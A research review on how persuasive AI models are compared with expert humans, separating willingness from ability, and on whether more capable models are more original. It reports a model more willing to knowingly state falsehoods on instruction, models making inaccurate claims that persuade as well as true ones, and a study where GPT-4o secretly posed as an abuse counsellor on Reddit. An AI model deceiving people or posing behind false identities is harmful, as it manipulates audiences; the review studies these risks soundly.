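Many models declined without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. Counting both outright refusals and corrections, refusal rates ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models declined more often, which is why the test ranked them low.

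If a model makes the attempt in a share *w* of cases and succeeds in a share *a* of its attempts, and if the cases it declines never mislead the listener, then

score = *w* × *a*.

Here *w* is willingness and *a* is ability. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted about 36% of cases and succeeded in 91% of those, so it scored about 33%. A hypothetical model that attempted 88% of cases and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score 55%. It would look far more dangerous than Sol despite being much less persuasive when it tried. Claude Fable 5.1 could not have scored above 16%, however persuasive it was.

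Scoring only the paragraphs that defended the false claim reversed the ranking. The models that most often declined to defend the claim were generally the most successful when they did, and the test's average correlation with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

This correction may go too far. A model that often refuses to defend false claims may agree mainly when the claim is harmless or easy to believe, in which case its 91% would come from an easier set of cases than another model's 63%. GPT-4.1 mini was also both the listener and the judge of whether a paragraph defended the claim, so a clumsy defence could be excluded from the count instead of lowering the success rate.

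Willingness to persuade doesn't consistently rise or fall as models improve, either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models tried to persuade people on subjects such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking, whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of cases, continuing a decline from earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost all cases, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that combined willingness with ability would have shown Google's models becoming much more persuasive and OpenAI's and Anthropic's becoming less so, even if the models' ability had not changed.

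Refusals hardly affected Chen, Kalla and Le's results. Their chatbots argued ordinary political positions, and the only refusal came in one conversation, where Claude discussed both sides instead. Their figures are therefore good measures of the models' ability to persuade under the instructions given. Results on manipulative tasks are much less reliable measures of ability, because a low score may reflect safety training that someone with access to the model's parameters could remove.

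### Models released since mid-2026

The evidence on the newest models comes mainly from simulated audiences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. One test measured whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic ran it on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, so the score reflects ability more than willingness.

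That version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated. Running a campaign also requires planning and using software, so even a clear result would not measure persuasive writing alone. Still, the score is a reason not to rely only on Claude Fable 5.1's poor results on the three manipulative tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, which used the released version.

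The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to knowingly make false statements when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. A small rise in its score on a deception test could therefore reflect greater compliance without any increase in skill.

AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, helped to run the British conversation experiments, so it is well placed to test newer models on people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, concludes from those experiments that persuasiveness rises with scale both for open models and for models that developers had post-trained themselves. The second claim is too strong, because the estimate for developer-post-trained models was too uncertain to show whether scale helped.

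Between January and late October 2026, AISI's research blog listed no experiments on how persuasive newer models are. Its posts on human influence covered flattery and whether chatbots admit to being machines. Most of the other tests it listed concerned cybersecurity and the control of AI agents.

### An experiment that would separate ability from willingness

A better experiment would take several generations of models from each company and test two versions of each model, the released one and a helpful-only one. Both would be given the same tasks with real people. Some tasks would call for honest argument and others for mild, harmless deception that the researchers explained afterwards. The researchers would use the released version to measure how often a model attempts the tasks, and the helpful-only version to measure how well it persuades. Because the helpful-only version would attempt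 nearly every task, its results would not be skewed toward easy cases.

The researchers would also need to include one unchanged model in every round, as happened by accident with Grok 4, and enough participants to measure any drift precisely. They should test each model with several different instructions, because GPT-5 could rank first or last depending on which one it received. To connect the results with linguistic skill, they would need independent readers to rate the clarity and tone of the writing separately from the strength of its evidence, and would then compare models that scored the same on one but differently on the other.

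Detecting a two-point difference between two models would take nearly 4,000 people per model, judging by the precision of Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment. That is expensive but possible. Getting access to the models is harder, because developers rarely give outsiders a version without safeguards. AISI has sometimes tested models whose safeguards differed from those of the public version, so it could run at least part of such an experiment.

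## Whether models beat expert humans by eloquence or by quantity of information

People differ greatly in eloquence, so comparing skilled persuaders with ordinary ones is another way to test how much eloquence matters. The earlier studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled showed no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared mostly newer models with much stronger human persuaders, including world champion debaters, and the models were clearly more persuasive.

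### Five groups of human persuaders

The team ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after exchanging typed messages with a person or a model arguing for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics.

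The six models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All six were told to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
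| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| Models | 6 | | | 13.9 points |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their results compared with the models'.

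The models' 13.9 points is their average over the first two experiments. Including the third, in which they faced the canvassers, lowers the average by about a point. The models led the debaters by 6.0 points within the first experiment, or by 4.6 if the comparison uses the models' average over all three.

No individual came close either. The team estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and the largest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points.

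### How much skill adds among people

Elite debaters were 3.6 points, or about three quarters, more persuasive than random laypeople. This gap probably overstates what eloquence contributes, because the debaters had also researched the issues and practised the task, and they had more money at stake. The tournament winners, who had no paid research time and did not need a debating background, still came within about a point of the debaters.

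The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career, yet the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. Canvassers' skill may depend on being heard and seen. The team's statistical model detected no variation in persuasiveness among the debaters. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so the model could have missed modest differences, but it would probably have detected a few people who were far more persuasive than the rest.

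In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were not visibly more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts.

Champion debaters' typed arguments are thus a few points more persuasive than ordinary people's, even with the effects of research and practice included. This is evidence that skill still matters above basic competence, contrary to the strictest form of the threshold view. Eloquence is also unlikely to explain all of the models' lead, because the models would have to be further above champion debaters in eloquence than champion debaters are above the public.

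### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the model that had beaten them. Debaters could use it to practise against the model, read the model's instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the model would have written at any point in those conversations.

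After two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The models' persuasive effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The team also held some of the models to human length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The new condition delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Because the models followed instructions about length only loosely, the team reset the requested length every day. If *E* is the desired average, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the next day's target was

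(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If messages had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, the target would be (51 − 30.5)/0.5, or 41 words, to bring the final average down to 51. The actual average was 55 words. This procedure matched only the averages, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits lowered the models' result by 4.2 points, although the models and their command of English were the same.

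The models' lead over the best human persuaders depended on how much they could write and how fast. A model limited to writing as much as a champion debater still persuades about as well as one, so the models were not winning just by producing a large number of poor arguments. This is an advance on early debating systems, which could not match professional debaters.

Typing also put the human persuaders at a particular disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, and 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute. The campaign advertisement in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment ran at about 140 words a minute. Debaters who could speak might say four times as much, whereas a model speaking aloud would have to slow to a pace people can follow. If quantity explains the models' lead, most of it should vanish in spoken conversation, which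 the team did not test.

### What the number of claims explains

In the earlier British experiments, claim density had predicted which models and instructions persuaded most, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it also explains the models' lead over people. The models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with models, a linear fit on the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the conditions' average persuasive effects. After the team adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between people and models was too small to distinguish from zero.

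Other results fit this explanation. When the team included the number of claims and the number of words in the same analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. The models' lead was also larger among participants who knew less about the issue, for whom more of the information would have been new. The lead was 7.0 points at the lower quartile of knowledge and 5.4 at the upper.

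The R² of 0.89 is less decisive than it sounds because it describes 13 averages rather than thousands of individual conversations. The R² among the human persuaders alone was also 0.89, but these two experiments included only four human groups, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would fit a straight line that well about once in 18 tries. Debaters also differ from laypeople in many ways besides how many claims they make.

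Constraining the models was an experimental test, but it changed several things at once. A 55-word reply has less room for facts, but also for explanation, examples, courtesy and answers to objections. A wait of a minute and a half may interrupt the conversation or give people time to think of counterarguments. The experiment had no condition with long, slow replies or short, fast ones, so it cannot separate the effects of length, speed and content.

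Participants' ratings of their partners provide a little evidence. The limits lowered ratings of the models' arguments and of how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 to 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to mean that the limits mainly affected information. That is reasonable, but the drops in feeling understood and enjoyment were more than half as large as the other two.

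A more serious difficulty is that the coached debaters and the constrained models tied, even though the models made far more claims in messages of about the same length. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to about four and a half. The constrained models made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the models should have won.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Cutting the models' claims from 37 to 12 cost 4.2 points, so each doubling of claims seems to be worth about 2.6 points. On that scale:

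- Coaching, which raised the debaters' claims by 54%, should have added about 1.6 points. It added 1.0, which is well within the margin of error.
- The constrained models, with about two and a half times as many claims as the coached debaters, should have led by about 3.6 points. They led by nothing, and the margin of error is too small to explain that.

The debaters were evtidently more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen better claims, explained them better or listened more carefully. Participants may also have given more weight to a partner who seemed human. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the constrained models in their adjustment for claims, people came out 1.4 points ahead of models, though the interval just reached zero. Rhetorical skill may therefore have played some part in these results, but the advantage belonged to the human persuaders, and the models overcame it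 by making more claims.

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little to the overall effect, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

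### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with them changing their minds. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89).

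As in the earlier British experiments, inaccurate claims seem to persuade people about as well as accurate ones, at least when they have only a few minutes and little reason to check. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Knowledge presumably helps a model find 37 relevant things to say, but an audience that can't tell whether they are true doesn't reward accuracy. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on the people who train and instruct the model.

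### Confident, complex and moral language

Some studies attribute more of models' persuasiveness to wording. The best is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while a persuader typed messages to them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

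Quiz takers chose the answer they were urged to pick 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5). People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones.

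Claude's messages were longer than the human persuaders' (about 70 words per question, compared with 14) and harder to read (an eighth-grade reading level, compared with third or fourth grade). Claude also used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total certainty. Liu and colleagues estimated how much each of five features of the text contributed to Claude's lead. Only maximizers made a statistically significant contribution, so they suggest that part of Claude's advantage came from making extremely confident claims.

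Their own estimates make length look at least as important.

| Part of Claude's lead | Estimate in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through the number of words | 4.8 | −1.4 to 10.9 |
| Through maximizers | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Through boosters, hedges and emotional tone | about 0 | |
| Not explained by any of these | 1.7 | |

The estimate for the number of words is more than three times as large as the estimate for maximizers, but much less certain. Nearly all of Claude's conversations were probably longer than nearly all of the human ones, which leaves few of similar length to compare. The lack of a statistically significant result for length does not show that length was unimportant. The analysis was also exploratory, and the density of maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of how Claude writes.

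The team's second experiment, which tested DeepSeek V3, doesn't fit the confidence explanation well. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models used fewer maximizers and boosters (words such as "deeply") than the human persuaders but were still more persuasive. Adjusting for these words and for hedges such as "maybe" did not reduce the models' lead. Confident wording may matter more in a quiz, where a person who doesn't know the answer has little else to go on, than in a 14-minute argument about policy.

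Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question, by about one point with each further question, while the humans stayed equally effective. Much of the decline came after quiz takers had caught Claude promoting an answer they were sure was wrong. They chose Claude's answer 73% of the time before this happened and 60% afterwards. People who caught a human persuader doing the same still trusted that person about as much as before. Repetitive phrasing may have contributed to Claude's decline, since a newer Claude model that coded the transcripts found far more recurring rhetorical devices in the models' messages than in the human ones.

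Complex and moral language has even less support as a cause. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 comparison, in which Claude 3 Opus and the human writers had been about equally persuasive. Claude's arguments scored about one school year higher on readability formulas and used a more varied vocabulary. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the words are, was 111, compared with 103 for the human arguments. Claude also used about 12 words with moral overtones per argument, such as "dignity" and "suffering", compared with 10 for people, but the emotional tone was the same.

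All the word totals in the paper are multiples of three, which suggests that the statistical tests count each argument three times, once for each participant who read it. Correcting for this would widen the margins of error by about 70%, but the main differences would remain.

Claude's language was measurably more elaborate than the human writers', but it was no more persuasive to readers. Carrasco-Farré suggests that complexity might reduce persuasion while moral language increases it, so the two cancel out, but stresses that the analysis cannot establish causation. The simplest reading is that neither complexity nor moral language matters much at these levels.

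Most comparisons of this kind do not separate wording from quantity. In the study described in UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 used more long words than human persuaders, wrote four times as many sentences, and offered practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands. Any of these could explain its success.

### Who people think they are talking to

The same words can persuade more or less depending on who people believe wrote them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue against the participant's original view.

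Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones, so participants may have seen little point in trying to persuade it. The replies came from the same source in both groups, so better writing by the model cannot explain the difference.

This may account for some of the models' lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model, but a 294-word reply in under a second is a strong hint that it came from a model. Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies led participants to rate them 7.5 points more human. If people argue back more against a partner who seems human, the limits would have made the models less persuasive for a reason unrelated to the number of claims.

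The evidence on this is mixed. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which a chatbot's effect on beliefs did not depend on whether people saw it as a machine or a person. Conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute, whereas the best time to exercise is partly a matter of taste, so people may find their own counterarguments more useful on questions like exercise.

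Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that people may see humans as more fallible than chatbots, which could explain why facts seemed to work better for chatbots than for human persuaders. The later experiments cast doubt on that difference, since the human groups that made more claims were also more persuasive.

A false identity can also make a model more persuasive. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, it reached about the 98th. The secret accounts used invented backgrounds, including that of a counsellor specialising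 in abuse. The two tests measured different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much lying adds. But a counsellor's testimony carries weight because of who seems to be giving it, so it could move a reader even if it was plainly written.

### Donations

Changing a rating costs participants no money, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. In their fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves.

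Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Claude persuaded more people to give something (by 6 percentage points) and drew larger gifts from those who gave.

This is the team's best evidence that the models' advantage extends beyond what people say they believe. Linch objects that the paper overstates this evidence, because people may not decide about fractions of a pound as they do about ordinary giving. People who have just received an unexpected pound may give it away more easily than their own money. The canvassers also had to work in an unfamiliar medium, without the voice and presence that street fundraising depends on.

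The experiment provides less evidence about the cause of the advantage, because it had no version of Claude with limits on length or speed. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes, so they gave Claude a different instruction here. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, from emotional appeal to help with planning a donation. Such uniform ratings may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced more than they reflect Claude's methods.

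### What remained after several months

In September 2026, the team contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

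The models had lost about 85% of their effect. Their lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, though it was still statistically significant. Earlier follow-ups, which covered only a month or two, found that more of the effect remained. In Britain, GPT-4o had kept more than a third of its effect after a month, and David Rand said the American election chatbots had kept one third of theirs, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

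Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last, so if the models had merely overwhelmed people with text, their effect might have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this, as the models kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. But the human figure is so imprecise that the true share could be anywhere from zero to a quarter, so the comparison can't show whether people had thought the models' arguments through.

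The effect on donations did not visibly last. When participants in the fourth experiment received another pound about four and a half months later, those who had talked with Claude gave only 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk with a model, since each conversation could renew the effect. In the quiz experiments, though, the models became less persuasive with repeated contact because people had the chance to notice their errors.

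## Whether more capable models are more original

Creativity tests give mixed evidence on whether models with better language skills are also more inventive. In several comparisons, larger models gave more correct answers than smaller ones, but their answers were less varied. But people who rated product ideas found those from the most capable models more original than most human ideas.

### How researchers score originality

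The best-known tests come from psychology. One is the alternate uses task, which asks for uses for an everyday object and has human judges or an automatic scorer rate how original each one is. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten versions of a task about plastic bottles and collected 100 answers to each version from each model. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality, and the wording of the instruction for 36%. Another 11% was chance variation between one model's answers to the same instruction, so a test that takes only one answer from each model can misrank them. Longer ideas tended to score higher (correlation 0.35), but the ranking of the models held after a correction for length.

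In the divergent association task, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Each pair of nouns scores 100 × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two words' numerical representations, and the test-taker's score is the average over all pairs. Two words with the same meaning score 0. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that no family of models scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary, which is a serious flaw in using this test on models. They therefore designed a version in which the words must also relate to a cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition".

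Counting rare word sequences has a similar weakness. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that people considered only a small minority of expressions with highly unusual wording to be creative. When open-weight models used rarer wording, their expressions were also less likely to make sense in context, but human writing showed no such effect.

In programming and chemistry, researchers can score correctness and novelty separately. They check correctness by running the program or calculating the molecule's properties, and novelty by measuring how much the result differs from known solutions. Many studies then combine the two scores, which can hide how each one changed.

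### How a combined score can rise while novelty falls

In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored more than 20 models from 0 to 100 on each of correctness, originality and surprise, then averaged the three scores. The table compares two models from the same family on trivia questions.

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 52.8 | 75.5 |
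| Originality | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Surprise | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary average | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Geometric mean | 24.3 | 15.9 |

The larger model gained 22.7 points in correctness and lost 18.8 across the other two scores, so its average rose slightly. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises a very low score much more heavily. By that measure, the larger model was about a third less creative on the same answers.

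The lower originality score doesn't mean much here, because it counts the distinct correct answers a model gives to one question. Most trivia questions have only one correct answer, so a high score may reflect little more than varied phrasing. The surprise score is higher when a model is less confident in its correct answers, so it penalises justified confidence.

### Tests in which larger models were less varied

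The programming tests in *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measure invention better because different programs can solve the same problem. Some of its 1,859 problems require a model to combine techniques from different areas, while others forbid the usual method. In one problem of the second kind, the model must work out how many hamburgers a cook can make with certain ingredients and a fixed budget, without using binary search, the standard method. The novelty score measures how much a program differs from existing solutions in structure and text. The creativity score is correctness multiplied by novelty, so a program that fails scores zero.

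Across six Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, correctness rose with size while novelty fell or levelled off. The creativity score, which multiplies correctness by novelty, still rose because the gains in correctness outweighed any loss of novelty. Step-by-step reasoning helped models when the usual method was forbidden, but made almost no difference when they had to combine techniques.

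These results do not show that larger models are worse at finding new solutions. The average novelty score includes programs that fail, so it may have fallen partly because larger models write fewer strange programs that don't work. The team also used a setting that makes a model give something close to its most likely answer every time. The pattern does not hold between model families. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved about four times as many of the combination problems as Qwen2.5-7B and nearly six times as many of the others. Its programs were more novel on both kinds of problem.

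Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, checked whether small models' variety consisted mostly of failures. They asked models for molecules with given properties, such as the ability to pass from the blood into the brain. Software then checked four things about each molecule:

- It was chemically valid.
- It was predicted to have the requested property.
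- It was missing from a reference collection of about 250,000 molecules.
- The model had not already produced it in the same batch.

The "fully creative" share counts only molecules that pass all four checks, meaning they are both new and suitable. It was 39.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 12.6% for the version with 70 billion. For the earlier Llama 3, it was 55.6% and 20.5%. The larger Llama 3.1 met the request more often than the smaller one but produced many more duplicates.

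This is the strongest evidence that a larger model can produce fewer useful new results, but repetition may be easy to reduce. All the models in the comparison ran at the same temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. When Tao and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 1 for the smaller Llama 3, the molecules became more varied and no less successful. They did not try different temperatures on the larger model. A chemist can also discard repeats and ask for more molecules, though this takes more computation.

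Examples can also make a model repeat itself. GPT-3.5 rarely produced molecules that were likely to bind to a particular protein. Showing it ten examples raised its success rate for one protein from 15% to 54%, but the share of molecules that were successful and neither repeats nor already in the reference collection rose only from 15% to 19%.

Nakajima and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their cue-word test, where smaller models generally produced more varied words and larger ones kept closer to the cue. Their main score measures only variety, provided that a model's words are more relevant than random ones. This threshold is low, so the score favours models that barely meet it. The result is better evidence of a difference in how models balance variety and relevance than of greater creativity in small models. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesise that scale and post-training cause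 the difference.

### Tests in which more capable models did better

In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks and scored their answers for quality, novelty and diversity. Novelty means how much an answer differs from ordinary or existing ones, and diversity means how much a model's own answers differ from each other. They compared "frontier-scale" models, which researchers can in practice use only over the internet, with models small enough for researchers to run themselves.

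| Score, from 0 to 1 | Best smaller open model | Best frontier-scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Novelty | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Diversity | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| *By type of task* | | |
| Creative writing | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics and programming | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Divergent thinking | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The best frontier-scale models led by more than 15% on quality, novelty and diversity. Their lead nearly disappeared on divergent thinking, which includes the alternate uses and unrelated-word tasks. Hou and colleagues suggest that developers train models for writing, mathematics and programming because customers want those skills, and that they have little reason to train models for tasks such as listing uses for a bottle.

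Novelty rose with capability in CreativityPrism but not in CreativeBench, partly because the two define novelty differently. In CreativityPrism's mathematics task, a solution counts as novel only if it is also correct, so a model that is better at mathematics gets a higher novelty score. Measures of novelty also agree poorly with one another. Models that scored higher for surprising turns in short stories tended to score slightly lower for unfamiliar solutions in programming (correlation −0.25).

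Novelty varied irregularly with size within model families. The Qwen2.5 models scored 0.40 for novelty at 7 billion parameters, 0.34 at 32 billion and 0.49 at 72 billion. Frontier-scale models differ from the others in training data and post-training as well as size, so their lead doesn't show that size is the cause.

He and colleagues' results also suggest that size isn't decisive. The Qwen2.5 models' combined scores on four text tasks rose from 31.9 at 7 billion parameters to 35.0 at 14 billion, then stayed at about 35 up to 72 billion. But QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, scored 54.3, compared with 35.4 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and it was more original on every task. As with persuasion, a change in post-training at a fixed size made more difference than a large change in size.

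In story writing, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored higher than the smallest for originality (66.2 against 53.4) but lower for coherence and fit with the prompt (44.7 against 52.7). Larger models therefore did not always gain quality and lose novelty. Another language model judged the stories, so these scores are less reliable than a test of whether a program works.

Haase and colleagues found that reasoning improved originality but reduced the number of ideas. On an originality scale from 1 to 5, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 scored 0.12 points higher than the ordinary version, but it listed an average of 30 uses instead of 48. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models in the test, was the most original and listed the fewest uses.

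### What people think of models' ideas

The best evidence that capable models can be original comes from human ratings. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten everyday products. Half of the tasks supplied a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus when the product was a backpack, and half asked for a feature that met a user need. Another 1,002 people rated the 2,800 ideas from 1 to 5.

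With a random source, people's ideas averaged 2.93 for originality, compared with 3.83 for OpenAI's o3 and 3.76 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.02, which was not reliably better than people. When the task was to meet a user's need, people averaged 2.57 and every model scored higher. Raters also found the models' ideas more useful but less feasible than people's.

When people had a random source to work from, the most original tenth of their ideas matched or slightly exceeded the models' top tenth in originality, but those ideas were much less useful. One person, given a pickle as the source, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters gave it 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. A model that was also given a pickle, but asked for a car idea, proposed capsules that seal scratches. People mostly borrowed the look or feel of the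 source, while models more often borrowed how it works.

This supports the view that the most capable models are more original than weaker ones, at least in short ideas for consumer products. It doesn't show that language skill is the reason, and an average rating of single ideas doesn't measure how varied a model's ideas are when thousands of people ask it for help.

### Why post-training narrows a model's answers

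Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through each stage of post-training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On average across 15 tasks, two finished versions kept only 34% and 38% of the pretrained model's variety.

Imitation caused much of the loss of variety. One version learned from 2.3 million examples written by two other models and lost 62% of its original variety at that stage. The other learned from a broader mixture and had lost 38% by the same point. It lost another 23% when developers trained it on preferences, by showing it pairs of answers and making the better one more likely.

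Preference training narrows answers for a mathematical reason. Developers want answers with high ratings, but they also add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal result of this compromise gives each answer *y* a probability

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where π₀(*y*) is the answer's original probability, *r*(*y*) is its rating and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model is equally likely to begin a story in either of two ways, and that people rate one beginning 0.6 and the other 0.5. If β is 0.05, the first becomes exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. It now appears 88% of the time, although people only slightly preferred it.

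Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one programming test, compared with about 60% in mathematics and 83% in following detailed instructions.

One finished version wrote better stories than the pretrained model, with more varied wording, but its stories were more alike in content. The variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a standard measure, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The pretrained model's 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 completely different ones, and the finished version's to about 2.6. A model acting as judge preferred the finished version's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. A separate test suggested that the plots still differed in their details.

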